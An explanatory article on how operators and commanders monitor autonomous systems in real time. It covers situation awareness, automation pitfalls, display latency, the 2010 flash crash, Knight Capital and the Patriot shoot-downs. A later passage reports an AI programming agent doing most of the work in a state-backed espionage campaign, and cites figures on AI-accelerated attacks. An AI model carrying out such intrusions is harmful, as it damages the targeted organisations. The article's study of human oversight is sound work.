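# Showing operators and commanders what autonomous systems are doing in real time

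## What a display of machine activity has to do

A display of machine activity is any screen, panel or set of alarms that people use to follow an automatic system while it works. Control rooms and cockpits have long had them. Following these systems has become harder as machines have begun to choose their own actions, faster and in greater numbers than a person can track. Examples include programs that defend computer networks, groups of drones, and software agents built on language models. Research on these displays draws on human factors (the branch of engineering concerned with how people work with machines), computer security and military command.

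In a research contest, programs defended a simulated network of thirteen computers by monitoring it, cleaning infected machines and setting up decoys. In *Autonomous Cyber Defence* (2023), a joint report from research centres at the Alan Turing Institute in Britain and Georgetown University in the United States, Lohn, Knack and colleagues timed the winning entry. It took 0.97 milliseconds on average to choose an action, so it could make about a thousand choices a second, although a real network would take longer to carry them out. In June 2023 the researchers found no system of this kind in operational use. But suppose one is running tonight, with one person on shift to look after it, and at 2.14 a.m. it takes computer nine, which handles the payroll, out of service.

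The program is an autonomous system, a machine or program that chooses and carries out actions without a person approving each one. The operator is the person on shift, who watches a particular system and can redirect or stop it. The commander decided that the program could run on this network and within what limits (it may take a machine out of service, for example, but never erase a disk). The commander also answers for the result, and in a company may be the head of security. The operator needs to know about computer nine now, while the commander needs to know whether the limits still make sense, often across several systems at once. Armed forces seek this kind of overview from a common operating picture, one shared display for several commands.

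### Three levels of awareness

At 2.14, the operator needs situation awareness. Pew's *An Introduction to the Concept of Situation Awareness* relies on the human-factors researcher Mica Endsley, who defines it in one sentence as perceiving the elements of one's surroundings, comprehending what they mean, and projecting their status into the near future. Endsley's chapter in the same 1994 volume treats these as three levels, each depending on the one below.

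At the first level, the operator perceives that the program has taken computer nine out of service and that traffic from that machine to an unfamiliar outside address has stopped. At the second level, the operator interprets these facts in light of the network's purpose. Computer four contacted the same address an hour ago, so an intruder is probably moving between machines, and the payroll has to run at six. At the third level, the operator projects what will happen next. The program will probably take out computer four, which holds files the morning staff will want. An operator who foresees this can still intervene.

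Endsley points out that a novice may perceive everything a veteran does and still be far worse at combining it. A screen that lists every element therefore leaves the operator with most of the work of understanding the situation. Endsley wants designers to present information already integrated, in a form that helps the operator anticipate what will happen next.

Endsley uses the USS *Vincennes*, the American warship that shot down an airliner in 1988 and killed everyone aboard, to show why awareness should be kept separate from the decision that follows it. Based on accounts of the accident, Endsley attributes the error to the crew's belief that the aircraft was hostile, not to the rule they then applied, which was to warn off a hostile aircraft and fire if it ignored the warning. Confusing identification signals and a lack of direct information about changes in altitude had misled the crew,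 so better training in when to fire would not have helped much.

Pew reports, and partly accepts, the sceptical view that situation awareness is just a grand name for doing the job well. Pew holds that nobody can define it apart from the demands of a particular situation, though some of the skills behind it may be general. There can therefore be no universal list of things to display. Pew does offer a standard for judging awareness. The ideal is what experts, working at leisure, would conclude that the crew needed to know. The obtainable ideal is the part of it that people with ordinary human limits could have got from well-designed sources. When a program can make a thousand choices a second, the obtainable ideal is much less than the ideal, and it is only fair to judge the operator and the display against what was obtainable.

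The operator's awareness also cannot substitute for the commander's. Endsley argues that when two team members both need a fact, it is not enough for one of them to know it perfectly.

### Approving, supervising and reviewing

How soon the operator must know something depends on what power the operator has kept. In one arrangement, the operator must approve each action, so the program proposes to take computer nine out of service, then waits. (By the definition above, a program under this rule is not autonomous.) If the operator takes five seconds to read the proposal and agree, the program could have made about five thousand choices in that time. Speed was the reason for having the agent, and Lohn and colleagues observe that it loses this advantage when it must wait for approval at every step.

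Under supervision with the power to stop, the program acts at once and the operator steps in when something looks wrong. This keeps the speed, but the operator has no control until they notice a problem. Stopping the program also doesn't reverse what it has already done. Somebody can put the payroll computer back into service in a few minutes, but the data on an erased disk may be gone for good. With review afterwards, people give up all control over what the program does during the night. Someone reads the record the next morning, works out what happened, and changes the program or its limits.

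A single system can run under all of these rules at once. Lohn and colleagues suggest matching the level of autonomy to the complexity of the action and the harm an error would do, and they leave open whether some actions should always need a person's authorisation. They add that human defenders rarely have complete freedom to act either. On the night shift, this might mean approval for erasing a disk, supervision for interrupting a service, and review for setting up a decoy. For approval, the display would then have to show one proposed action and its likely consequences. For supervision, it would have to show the present state and where things are heading, and for review, the complete record in chronological order.

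Whether a person can supervise live depends on how quickly the harm arrives. Several of the experts whom Lohn and colleagues interviewed warned that the tempo of cyber operations could exceed human capacity, but some attacks leave a person plenty of time despite the millisecond figure. Large files take time to move even between machines, and an automated attacker may go slowly to avoid detection.

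### What automation takes away from the operator

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) criticizes a seemingly sensible compromise, in which a person supervises the machine and has the power to stop it. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, wrote about industrial process plants, with some examples from aircraft. She argued that designers who regard the operator as unreliable automate whatever they can and leave the operator the tasks they could not think how to automate. The operator gets an arbitrary collection of hard jobs, plus the job of watching.

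Automation has removed the practice that operators need for the hard jobs. Physical skills deteriorate without use, so someone who used to run the plant by hand may be a beginner again after a long spell of monitoring. Knowledge fades too, because people recall efficiently only what they recall often. Yet operators are called to take over when something has already gone wrong, which is when they need more skill and a lighter workload than usual.

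Operators also become less involved in a process when a machine runs it. An operator who is running a process keeps in mind conclusions about what it has been doing and what it will do next, rather than raw readings, and these conclusions take time to build up. Bainbridge mentions manual operators who came into the control room fifteen to thirty minutes before taking over, to get the feel of the plant. An operator responding to an alarm at 2.14 a.m. doesn't have that time and will make decisions with very little knowledge of what the process has been doing.

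Watching is no easier. Bainbridge cites vigilance studies in which even highly motivated people could not keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. An alarm can replace constant watching, but someone has to notice when the alarm is broken. Making operators write down readings does not solve the problem, since people can copy numbers without noticing what they are. A busy network is different because its screen is never quiet, but the event that matters is still rare and appears among thousands of harmless ones.

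Bainbridge's most serious point is that no person can check in real time whether a computer is following its rules correctly, because the computer was given the job for deciding faster than a person, with more factors and more exact criteria. An operator can only judge whether the results look acceptable, and if the designers brought in the computer because human judgement was not good enough, it is unclear how reliable that judgement is. Automatic control can also hide a fault by compensating for it until the trend is beyond control. For example, a network program that cleaned the same computer every ten minutes would keep the payroll running but might leave an intruder inside. Bainbridge therefore recommends that automatic systems fail obviously.

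Bainbridge's remedies are only partly about displays. Showing target values beside actual ones helps, but an operator will not keep looking at a screen if failure is very unlikely. Bainbridge also proposes a short period of hands-on control in every shift and practice on simulators. Where a person must follow the computer's decisions, the computer should use methods and work at a rate that the person can follow, even if that is less efficient. Where failure comes within seconds, only a reliable automatic response will do, and if that is impossible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, the plant should not be built. The paper is a short argument supported by other people's studies, and some of it is deduction, including its best-known irony, that the most successful systems, which hardly ever need a person, may need the most spending on operator training. Still, the reasoning seems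 to apply to the night shift almost unchanged.

### Records, displays and reasons

Engineers asked to let the operator "see what the program is doing" might supply any of four things. A log is a record of events stored for later use. Telemetry is data a system sends about its own state and actions, usually as a stream while it runs. A display is a selection of that data arranged for a person to read. An explanation is an account of why the system acted as it did. For computer nine, the log holds a line with a time and an action code, and the telemetry includes the machine's changing status. The display might be a diagram of the network with one box greyed out, but only an explanation would connect the grey box with the outside address.

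Observability is how far people can know a system's state and actions from the data it gives out. Transparency is how far a display lets a person understand the system's goals, its reasons and its likely next actions. In Endsley's scheme, observability supports the first level of awareness, and transparency supports the second and third. A system can have either without the other. The contest winner that Lohn and colleagues timed ran on neural networks with 20,938 adjustable numbers, which is tiny by current standards. An engineer could print every one of them beside a full list of the program's actions, and the operator would still not know why it chose computer nine. A display can also fail in the opposite way, by giving a fluent, plausible reason but no data to check it against.

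Lohn and colleagues interviewed 23 experts from government, industry, universities, defence research and international law, and from those interviews drew six requirements for autonomous cyber defence. Three of them concern the people in charge. Observability, in their usage, means capturing enough data, at fine enough resolution, to give operators an accurate and up-to-date picture, together with measures of how well the system is performing. Auditability means that the system generates logs and archives its decisions and the rationale for them, so that people can review them later and check that the actions were lawful and proportionate. Directability means that operators can redirect or terminate the system. (The others, adaptability, security and transferability, concern the program's own fitness for real networks.)

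These are informed opinions about systems that hardly existed at the time. They include no numbers, such as a limit on how old the "up-to-date" picture may be or how long a stop may take. The list does make clear that the requirements are separate. A perfect archive satisfies auditability even if nobody opens it for a week, and a stop button satisfies directability even if the operator cannot tell when to press it.

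### Four questions for any display

On 28 March 1979, a relief valve stuck open at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power station in Pennsylvania. Cooling water drained from a reactor for more than two hours while the operators believed the valve was shut, and the core was severely damaged. The control room had hundreds of alarms and indicators, but they failed in many of the ways a display can. Those failures suggest four questions to ask about any display.

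A display has to show activity in time for the decision it supports. A ten-second delay doesn't matter to a commander who is reconsidering next week's limits, but it is too long for an operator who has five seconds to save a disk. At Three Mile Island, the alarm printer fell more than two hours behind events.

A display has to show the true state of the machine. A light on the panel showed only that the signal to close the relief valve had gone out, but the operators thought it showed the state of the valve itself. A network display has the same fault if it greys out computer nine as soon as the program issues the command to disconnect it, without checking that the machine has left the network.

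A display has to show the information a decision depends on. The panel at Three Mile Island gave both the pressure and the temperature of the reactor's cooling water, but the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island found that nothing on it directly indicated that the combination meant the water was turning into steam. The operators had Endsley's first level of awareness, perceiving the elements, without the second, understanding what they mean. Similarly, a display can report computer nine's status correctly but omit the payroll.

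*Can a person read it in the time available?* More than a hundred alarms went off in the first few minutes, and the President's Commission found that the operators had no way to suppress the unimportant ones. One operator later told investigators about wanting to throw the alarm panel away. Making a display quick to read conflicts with the aims of the other three questions. Checking that a command took effect takes time, adding context fills the screen, and any filter that clears the screen may remove a line the operator needs.

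## Why the display runs behind the machine

The delay that matters to an operator runs from when a program acts to when a correction takes effect, and it has five parts. Software records the action, a network carries the record to the control room, and a computer processes it and draws it on a screen. The operator then reads the screen and decides what to do, and the command travels back to the program, which has kept working throughout.

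### Adding up the delay

If the program acts at a steady rate, one multiplication gives the number of actions it completes before a correction takes effect:

actions completed = action rate × total delay

Suppose the program on the night shift takes 20 actions a second. Recording an action and sending the record take 1 second, processing and drawing take 0.5 seconds, the operator needs 8 seconds to read and decide, and the command takes 0.5 seconds to get back. The total delay is 10 seconds, so if the program starts repeating a mistake with every action, it will make that mistake about 200 times before it stops, even if the operator reacts promptly and chooses correctly.

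Of those 200 actions, the program takes 30 before the first one appears on the screen, 160 while the operator reads and decides, and 10 while the command travels. Making every machine part of the loop instantaneous would only bring the total down to 160. Halving the operator's time would bring it down to 120, but unfortunately the machine delays are the ones engineers can easily shorten by spending money.

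The formula also gives the longest acceptable delay. If the commander can tolerate at most 20 wrong actions and the program takes 20 actions a second, the total delay must be one second or less. An operator who needs eight seconds can't meet that limit with any display. The commander could slow the program to two actions a second, which is roughly what Bainbridge recommended where people must monitor a computer's decisions. Otherwise, an automatic mechanism has to stop the program.

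The formula makes two simplifications. It counts all actions alike, though 200 unnecessary decoys are less trouble than one erased disk. It also treats the delay as constant, though it usually varies under load. Suppose 1,000 records arrive every second and the computer can process 900. After a minute, 6,000 records are waiting, and the newest will reach the screen almost seven seconds late. After an hour, the lag is nearly seven minutes. The alarm printer at Three Mile Island fell behind in much the same way. Since a system in trouble tends to produce more records than a healthy one, the display is likely to be slowest during an emergency.

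### What a person can read in time

Many screens redraw 60 times a second. If a program produces 1,000 events a second, about 17 fall within each frame, so a live display has to merge events or drop some. Merging turns 17 routine checks into a number on a counter, which loses their order and may hide an unusual one. Dropping is riskier, because if the screen shows one random event from each frame, an important event has about a 6% chance of appearing. A sensible designer would merge routine events and show rare or irreversible ones separately, but that requires knowing in advance which kinds will matter.

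Even one event per frame would be far too many to read. People read English silently at roughly four words a second, so an eight-word log entry takes two seconds, during which another 2,000 events arrive. Reacting can be much faster than reading, taking about a quarter of a second for someone waiting for one particular light with one button to press. But reaction time grows by a roughly constant amount each time the number of possible signals and responses doubles (psychologists call this Hick's law), and an operator facing an unfamiliar fault has many of both. The eight seconds in the example are enough to read about 32 words, with no time left to think, so they seem optimistic for anything except a familiar alarm with a practised response.

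Human attackers typically take 23.9 seconds for each input, while an AI-driven attack can produce one every 1.4 seconds, according to figures from Unit 42, the threat-research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reported in The Jerusalem Post's *AI cyberattacks are 1600% faster than humans, Palo Alto Networks reveals*. An attacker at a keyboard has to read the last result, choose a next step and type it, which is similar to an operator's job. If the operator on the night shift needed 23.9 seconds instead of 8, the total delay would be 25.9 seconds, and the program would complete about 518 actions in that time. That number would rise further if the same person had several machines to watch.

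### The market crash of 6 May 2010

Share trading was largely automated well before most other work, and regulators have investigated its failures in detail. At about 2.40 p.m. on 6 May 2010, the price of a heavily traded American futures contract that tracks the S&P 500 index of large companies fell 5% in five minutes, then recovered over the next ten. During that recovery, the prices of hundreds of shares and funds collapsed, some to a penny, before they recovered too.

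The US regulators for shares and futures, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), investigated together. Their staffs' findings came out on 30 September in the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*. Two weeks later Gregg Berman, a senior adviser at the SEC, gave a speech explaining how the staff had reached them. *Market Participants and the May 6 Flash Crash* (Berman, 2010) is particularly useful on what traders thought they were seeing.

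The public price feeds, which combine prices from all the exchanges, ran late that afternoon, and commentators repeatedly raised the delays as a possible cause over the summer. Some of the firms that normally stand ready to buy and sell told SEC staff they had noticed the delays. But most of these firms took their prices directly from the exchanges, and Berman concluded that the late public data had not really affected their trading in individual shares.

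The firms held back mostly because prices on their systems were moving so fast that they could not tell whether the market was really falling or the data was wrong. They couldn't trade on wrong data, and they weren't sure they wanted to trade even if it was right. Many cut back or stopped altogether, which left fewer buyers and made the falls worse. Shares in Procter & Gamble, the household goods company, were down 23% in one minute and 36% in the next. Berman found it telling that buyers across the whole market did not come up with $25 million at the first of those prices, even though the share rose more than 25% in the five minutes after its low.

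In the formula, the human delay had become far longer than the machine delays. A display that showed the age of each price, and whether independent feeds agreed on it, might have let firms determine sooner whether the data was bad. It would not have kept everyone trading, since some firms had also reached their limits on risk and losses.

A faster display would not have closed another gap that the CFTC found, because the figures traders saw were accurate but covered only a small part of the market. Traders in the futures contract could see the offers within about a tenth of a percent of the current price, and the volume of those offers stayed steady through the morning and most of the afternoon. The CFTC later examined the complete list and found that offers to buy had fallen from about 100,000 contracts at the start of the day to below 50,000 by mid-afternoon and 15,000 by 2.40. Over the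 next four minutes or so they fell to about 1,000.

### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital was a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. Its order router, SMARS, split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the exchanges. In the days before 1 August 2012, a technician installing new code missed one of the router's eight servers. That server still held a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003 and that, since a change in 2005, could no longer detect when an order had been filled. When the market opened at 9.30 a.m. on 1 August, new orders triggered the old function, and it kept trading for customers whose orders had already been filled.

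The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order that Knight accepted without admitting or denying its findings, reports that the router produced 4 million trades from 212 customer orders in about 45 minutes, or nearly 1,500 a second. Knight ultimately lost more than $460 million, about $10 million for every minute the router ran.

From about 8.01 a.m., an hour and a half before the market opened, an internal system sent 97 automatic emails to a group of Knight staff. A separate set of early orders had triggered the emails, which were sent in real time, named the router and identified the error as "Power Peg disabled", referring to the old function. But Knight had never designed these messages as alerts and staff generally didn't look at them, so nobody acted on them before the opening or used them to diagnose the fault afterwards.

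Knight's main monitoring screen, PMON, showed the firm's positions from completed trades. Senior staff saw on it at the opening that large positions were accumulating in an account for trades that Knight's systems could not match to a customer's order. But the screen did not show the account's limit, so staff had to remember it, and no alarm went off when an account exceeded its limit. The screen also lagged when trading was heavy, so its reports were inaccurate that morning. Because the account held positions from several sources, staff could not quickly work out where these had come from.

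The limit on that account was $2 million. By the time the router stopped, Knight had unwanted positions of about $3.5 billion in shares it had bought and $3.15 billion in shares it had sold short (sold without owning them). That averages roughly $2.5 million a second, and at that pace the account would have passed its limit in the first second of trading. Even someone watching a perfect display constantly could not have acted fast enough to enforce the limit. Only an automatic block on new orders could have done so, and Knight had not connected the limit to one, although it did have an automatic shutdown for certain strategies in one of its trading groups.

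Knight's staff seem to have spent most of the 45 minutes looking for the cause. The firm had no procedure for when to disconnect a faulty system, so the technology team tried to diagnose the router while it was still trading. While trying to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, and those servers began to make the same mistake as the eighth. They could have disconnected the router without understanding the fault. If they had done so after a minute, Knight would have made about 90,000 unwanted trades at the average pace, rather than 4 million.

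### Live, delayed, slowed and forecast displays

Stopping a program and diagnosing it are different tasks, so it makes sense to give them different displays. A live display helps an operator decide whether to stop or redirect the program, provided there is time for the data to arrive, the operator to decide and the command to take effect. It doesn't need much detail. At Knight, a single figure for the account in large type, with the limit beside it, would probably have been more useful than a list of trades.

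Delaying the data by, say, half a minute gives a computer time to order the records, remove duplicates and confirm that commands took effect. The resulting display is too old for an emergency stop but may be better for a decision that can wait, such as whether to call in more staff or tighten the program's limits for the rest of the night. It needs to show the data's age prominently, because readers will otherwise assume it is current. PMON became a delayed display by accident.

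Slowed replay is for diagnosis, and it is practical only for short stretches. At one-hundredth of real speed, a second that contains 1,000 events takes 100 seconds to play and still shows ten events a second, more than anyone can read. Knight's 45 minutes would take 75 hours. Somebody therefore has to know roughly where to look before slowing the replay. A long event has to be sped up instead, as in the compressed replay shown to audiences of the 2016 Cyber Grand Challenge, a contest between programs that attack and defend software.

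A good replay also depends on good records. The SEC needed a dedicated team and three months to get the share-trading data for 6 May into a single database, because every exchange had its own formats and conventions. People who knew the data warned Berman and colleagues that nobody could reconstruct the afternoon to the millisecond. Berman's group worked mostly minute by minute, which was enough to establish that buyers had disappeared first from the futures market and then from the share market. That finding could inform new trading rules, and three months is an acceptable delay for that purpose. Even so, before the staff published their findings, the SEC had already approved a trial of automatic pauses for any S&P 500 share that moved 10% or more within five minutes.

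A forecast is meant to compensate for the delay by showing the state the system will be in when a command arrives. With a ten-second loop, it has to cover at least the next ten seconds. It can help an operator decide to intervene before the program has done anything wrong, but its usefulness depends heavily on how the computer makes the prediction. Extending the trend in Knight's account would have pointed towards billions of dollars within minutes, while a simulation of the router's intended behavior would have shown it stopping once it had filled the 212 orders. Simulations of that kind are least reliable when the program is faulty, so an operator should be able to see both the forecast and the measurements and tell them apart.

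### How much time attackers leave

Lohn and colleagues conclude that some tasks can stay at human speed, and that in others people can guide and adjust the defending program throughout an engagement. The warning about tempo comes from six of their interviews, and the partial answer about large files and deliberately slow attackers comes from two. An academic interviewed on 5 December 2022 seems to have made both points.

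A terabyte of stolen data takes more than two hours to cross a connection of one gigabit per second. An operator who needs ten minutes to notice the transfer, understand it and cut it off still prevents more than 90% of the data from leaving. The attacker's software may take thousands of small steps in those ten minutes, but how quickly the operator must act depends on how fast the data leaves.

The point about slow attackers is weaker. An attacker who takes one action an hour leaves plenty of time to respond, but only after somebody notices the action. On a network that produces 1,000 events a second, that action is hidden among 3.6 million others, and it is the kind of event that a display loses when it merges or drops events.

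Lohn and colleagues argue that the time to discovery matters less than whether defenders can act before the attackers achieve their goals. On the eve of Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, attackers released HermeticWiper, which disables computers by deleting software they need to start up. Within hours, engineers had analysed it and supplied the signatures security software needs to recognise it. But the attackers were already inside the networks, and HermeticWiper was still disabling computers in Ukraine at least a month into the war.

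More recent figures for attackers who use AI seem inconsistent largely because they measure different things. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that used the AI company's programming agent, Claude Code, against about 30 organisations. The report attributes the operation, which Anthropic detected and stopped, to a group backed by the Chinese state. The agent did 80 to 90% of the work and made thousands of requests, sometimes several a second, according to SecureWorld's *Anthropic: China-Linked Hackers Used AI to Automate Cyber Espionage Campaign*.

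Whole attacks take much longer than single requests. *AI Agents Breached an Enterprise Network in 10 Hours* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports a case, described by Unit 42, in which AI agents helped an attacker breach a company's network in under 10 hours, work that would once have taken weeks. *AI compresses cyberattack timelines, targets ungoverned AI identities* (Davison, 2026) reports that, according to the security company Sophos, attacks in general have shortened from weeks to days, though attackers still have to get in and then move from machine to machine. *Microsoft: AI Cuts Post-Compromise Attack Time to Minutes* (Coker, 2026) covers Microsoft's warning that AI has cut attack time to minutes, but only for the stage after the break-in. Palo Alto Networks (Unit 42's parent), Sophos and Microsoft all sell defences against such attacks, so they have some interest in alarming figures. Still,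 the figures are compatible, since single steps take a second or so, the stage after entry can take minutes, and a complete attack takes hours or days.

An operator with a ten-minute loop therefore has a reasonable chance against a ten-hour intrusion if the early signs are visible. The chances are worse after a break-in. At one input every 1.4 seconds, an attacker makes about seven inputs during a ten-second loop and more than 400 during a ten-minute one, so the operator would do better to isolate the affected machine first and investigate afterwards. A defending program could respond much faster. The simulated defender that Lohn and colleagues timed could make over 1,400 choices between two of the attacker's inputs, but such a program can use that speed only if the commander has decided before the shift which machines it may isolate without asking.

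## What a common operating picture shows and what it leaves out

Commanders are responsible for deciding in advance what a program may do alone, and military commanders do much of this work in front of a map. The common operating picture is a shared map with a symbol for each reported ship, aircraft and unit. American doctrine calls it the common operational picture, which the glossary in the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Operating Policy* (2024) defines as "a single identical display of relevant information shared by more than one Command". It is meant to help commands plan together and give every level of command situation awareness.

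Military users have argued about the word "identical" for more than twenty years. Nextgov's *Defense COPs out to UDOP* (2003) reported on a proposed alternative, the user-defined operational picture. One supporter wanted people to look at different things and then combine their views, because the goal was a common understanding, which does not require everyone to see the same screen. The Canadian article *Proposing a Common Operational Picture for Joint Operational Practitioners* cites a 2018 definition that lets users tailor the picture, and notes that Canadian joint doctrine often mentions the common operational picture but rarely examines the term.

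American practice was already looser than the definition. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Global Command and Control System Common Operational Picture Reporting Requirements* (2008), since replaced by newer rules, describes a shared database of objects that each user filters by area and role, so two officers can draw on the same data and see different maps.

### From a radar report to a symbol

When a ship's radar detects an aircraft, it reports a position and a time, and the ship's computer opens a track, the running record of one detected object. Later reports update the position, and the change in position over time gives course and speed. Under the 2008 rules, a track can be an aircraft, a ship, a ballistic missile or the location of a transmitter. A group of people and equipment, such as a tank battalion, appears as a unit.

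A radar on land may detect the same aircraft and create a second track, so a computer has to decide whether the two tracks are one object. Say the land radar's report is four seconds older and the aircraft flies 250 metres a second. The computer moves the older position forward by a kilometre. If the positions are then 600 metres apart, and the radars' typical errors are 300 and 400 metres, the combined error is the square root of 300² + 400², or 500 metres. The gap is 1.2 times the combined error, which is unremarkable, so the computer would probably merge the tracks. Wrongly merging the tracks of two aircraft that fly close together hides one of them, and failing to merge two tracks of the same aircraft leaves an aircraft on the map that does not exist.

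The next step is to identify each object. Military aircraft carry a transponder that answers a coded radio challenge, a system known as identification friend or foe (IFF). A correct reply is good evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but a missing reply is much weaker evidence that it is an enemy, since the transponder may be broken or the codes wrong. Computers and operators therefore also consider speed, route and flight plans. The American standard for military symbols, MIL-STD-2525, includes categories such as "assumed friend" and "suspect" for uncertain cases. Software then draws the symbol, normally blue for a friend, red for an enemy, green for a neutral and yellow for an unknown, with an icon inside for the type of object.

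Under the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Common Tactical Picture Reporting Requirements* (2012), the air, land, maritime and special operations parts of a joint task force each maintain a picture of their own area. The task force combines these into a common tactical picture, which goes to the regional command and becomes part of the theatre picture. The theatre pictures then feed into a global one. The rules assign responsibility for tracking every aircraft, satellite, ship and ground unit, but not for tracking software.

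People still enter some of the information by hand. The 2008 rules mention situation reports and spoken updates, and warn that typing may overburden staff, so commands can limit manual entries to the most important information. Merging information is difficult even with well-funded automation. According to Waterman (2025), the defence intelligence community has tried three times in the past decade to build a single stream of intelligence for commanders, and the first two attempts failed.

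The main American system for maintaining a common operating picture is the Global Command and Control System-Joint. Its critical sites must be available 99.8% of the time, which allows about 17.5 hours of unscheduled outage a year. A slowdown counts as an outage if it makes the global picture late or inaccurate, and sites must report an unscheduled outage within ten minutes of discovering it. AFCEA's *DISA C2 Upgrade Dramatically Expands Target Tracking* reports that version 6.1 can follow nearly a million moving objects, where earlier versions followed thousands. This extra capacity does not add new kinds of information to each track.

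### What a track holds and what a supervisor needs

A track usually has a number, an object type, a position with the time of the last report, a course and speed, an altitude or depth, an identity and a source. It often includes an estimate of the position error. For a crewed ship, that is most of what a commander needs from a map, because the commander can call the captain if the ship does something odd.

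Suppose a drone with no captain chooses its own route while searching a stretch of coast for a smuggler's boat. Its supervisor needs to know its current task (searching, or already following something) and its operating mode (flying itself, or obeying a person with a joystick). The supervisor also needs to know its authority, such as whether it may follow a boat across a border, its confidence that it has found the right boat, and its next action. Its condition matters too, since it may be running last month's software with one camera failed. A blue symbol moving south at 90 kilometres an hour would look the same under almost any combination of these.

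Some of this information exists elsewhere. Many small drones use MAVLink, an open standard for messages between a drone and its ground station. A "heartbeat" message, usually sent once a second, includes the flight mode, and other messages can carry much of the rest.

| A supervisor needs | A track usually has | MAVLink messages can carry |
|---|---|---|
| Current task | Nothing, unless somebody types a label | The number of the current mission step |
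| Operating mode | Nothing | The flight mode, such as manual or automatic |
| Authority | Nothing | A geographic boundary |
| Confidence | Position error and a graded identity | Error in the drone's own position |
| Next action | An estimate from course and speed | The remaining waypoints |
| Software state | Nothing | Software version and sensor faults |

The last column describes what a ground station can receive, and a particular screen may show less. The confidence row is the weakest, because the drone can report its own position as accurate to within two metres while its information about the boat is quite wrong.

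Newer military software shows more of what a machine is doing. Lattice, made by the American arms company Anduril, connects sensors and drones. According to its developer documentation, it keeps ordinary tracks, but for a machine under its control it can also list the tasks the machine accepts and the stage each assigned task has reached. A supervisor can then see that a drone is carrying out a search, but the reason it turned towards one boat and not another would still have to come from the program that made the choice.

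The common operating picture does show one kind of intention, since the 2008 rules allow overlays with boundaries, battle plans and the commander's intent. People draw these overlays to show what forces are supposed to do, but a drone operates within the limits stored in its software. If the commander moves a boundary on the map and nobody updates the drone, the map will look correct until the drone crosses the new line. A display could prevent this by drawing the boundary from the drone's settings and marking any difference from the commander's boundary.

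### The Patriot shoot-downs of 2003

The United States plans a separate command for autonomous warfare, and Tucker (2026) looks to earlier experience for guidance in *The Pentagon's autonomy command should draw on lessons old and new*. Some of the most painful experience comes from the Patriot air defence system. A Patriot battery has a radar, several missile launchers and a control van, where the crew watch symbols that a computer draws from the radar's tracks. In an automatic mode, the computer can launch missiles itself. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen.

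On the night of 22–23 March, a battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado that was returning to base. According to the Ministry of Defence's 2004 summary of the British inquiry, the battery's crew had been watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when the computer classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. Their screen showed the symbol for a missile coming towards them. They sent an IFF challenge and received no answer. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired in what they believed was self-defence.

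The computer had followed its rules, which were very broad because they covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, and an aircraft descending to land happened to match them. The inquiry thought that rules based on the weapons Iraq had should have been much tighter. It also found that if the crew had waited, the Tornado's path would probably have changed enough for the computer to reclassify it. But the crew had trained to react quickly and trust the system, and the symbol looked the same whether the match was strong or marginal. The track gave the wrong identity, though the position, course and speed it showed seem to have been right.

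The battery was also largely cut off, because its communications equipment was still in transit from the United States and it reached its headquarters by radio through a neighbouring unit. The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, reported in January 2005 that the problem was wider. Patriot batteries, radar aircraft and Navy ships lacked the links and software to exchange and match their tracks, though people tended to assume that they did so. A working common picture might well have saved the Tornado, because somebody else could have identified it.

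The board also criticised the IFF system, which had performed poorly in exercises before the war. It criticised the operating procedure too, which was largely automatic and suited to heavy missile attacks, whereas Iraq's were light. Patriot engaged nine ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. If the computer had mistaken one sortie in 10,000 for a missile, there would have been about four false missiles for nine real ones. With some 60 batteries in the region, several could observe each flight, which multiplied the chances of an error.

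On 2 April, Patriot missiles destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. This time the computer had a track for a ballistic missile that did not exist. According to Paul Scharre's book *Army of None* (2018), batteries had kept their launchers on standby since the Tornado's loss, as a precaution. When the false track appeared, an officer ordered the launchers to "ready". The system was in automatic mode, so it fired as soon as the launchers were ready.

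The officer seems to have expected another decision before any launch. Better tracking might have removed the false missile, but even a perfect map of the sky would not have shown what "ready" would do in that mode. That information should have appeared beside the launcher control, in words such as "will fire immediately".

The Defense Science Board wanted operators to have more involvement and control, with changes to the software, displays and training. John Hawley, a psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who had worked on Patriot for decades, believed that control alone would not be enough. *Patriot Wars* (2017) describes how automation turned crews from controllers into supervisors without giving them the expertise to supervise. Tests had exposed errors in classifying tracks well before the war, yet crews learned little about when to doubt the computer. Giving such a crew a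 veto adds little protection, because they have little basis for deciding when to use it. Bainbridge had predicted a similar problem in process plants twenty years before the war.

A better display would therefore have helped the crew that fired on the Tornado only up to a point. It could have listed which classification rules the track had met and by how much, and whether friendly aircraft were due on that route. A crew with a minute to spare could have read that, but to act on it they would also have needed training in which a missile symbol was sometimes wrong.

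### A domain without a natural map

Even a misidentified aircraft has a position, so people can look at the same spot while they argue about what it is. Location is much less useful for discussing software. The room that holds computer nine, from the night shift in the earlier example, is irrelevant to the operator, who needs to know that computer nine can reach computer four, that both have contacted the same outside address, and that the payroll depends on one of them.

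Breaking Defense's *Show Me The Battle* reports that Lieutenant General Vincent Stewart, then the deputy head of US Cyber Command, complained at a conference about looking at 27 displays and trying to work out how they connected. Stewart had once commanded tanks and knew to begin by asking about the terrain. A tank platoon that comes to a river has to find a bridge or a ford, but in cyberspace somebody may be able to turn the river off. Stewart said the command had no integrated cyber picture, and senior officials thought a good one might be a decade away.

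In *Cyber C2*, Salmond, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) of Australia's defence research organisation argue that cyberspace is hard to interpret because of its variety, malleability and velocity.

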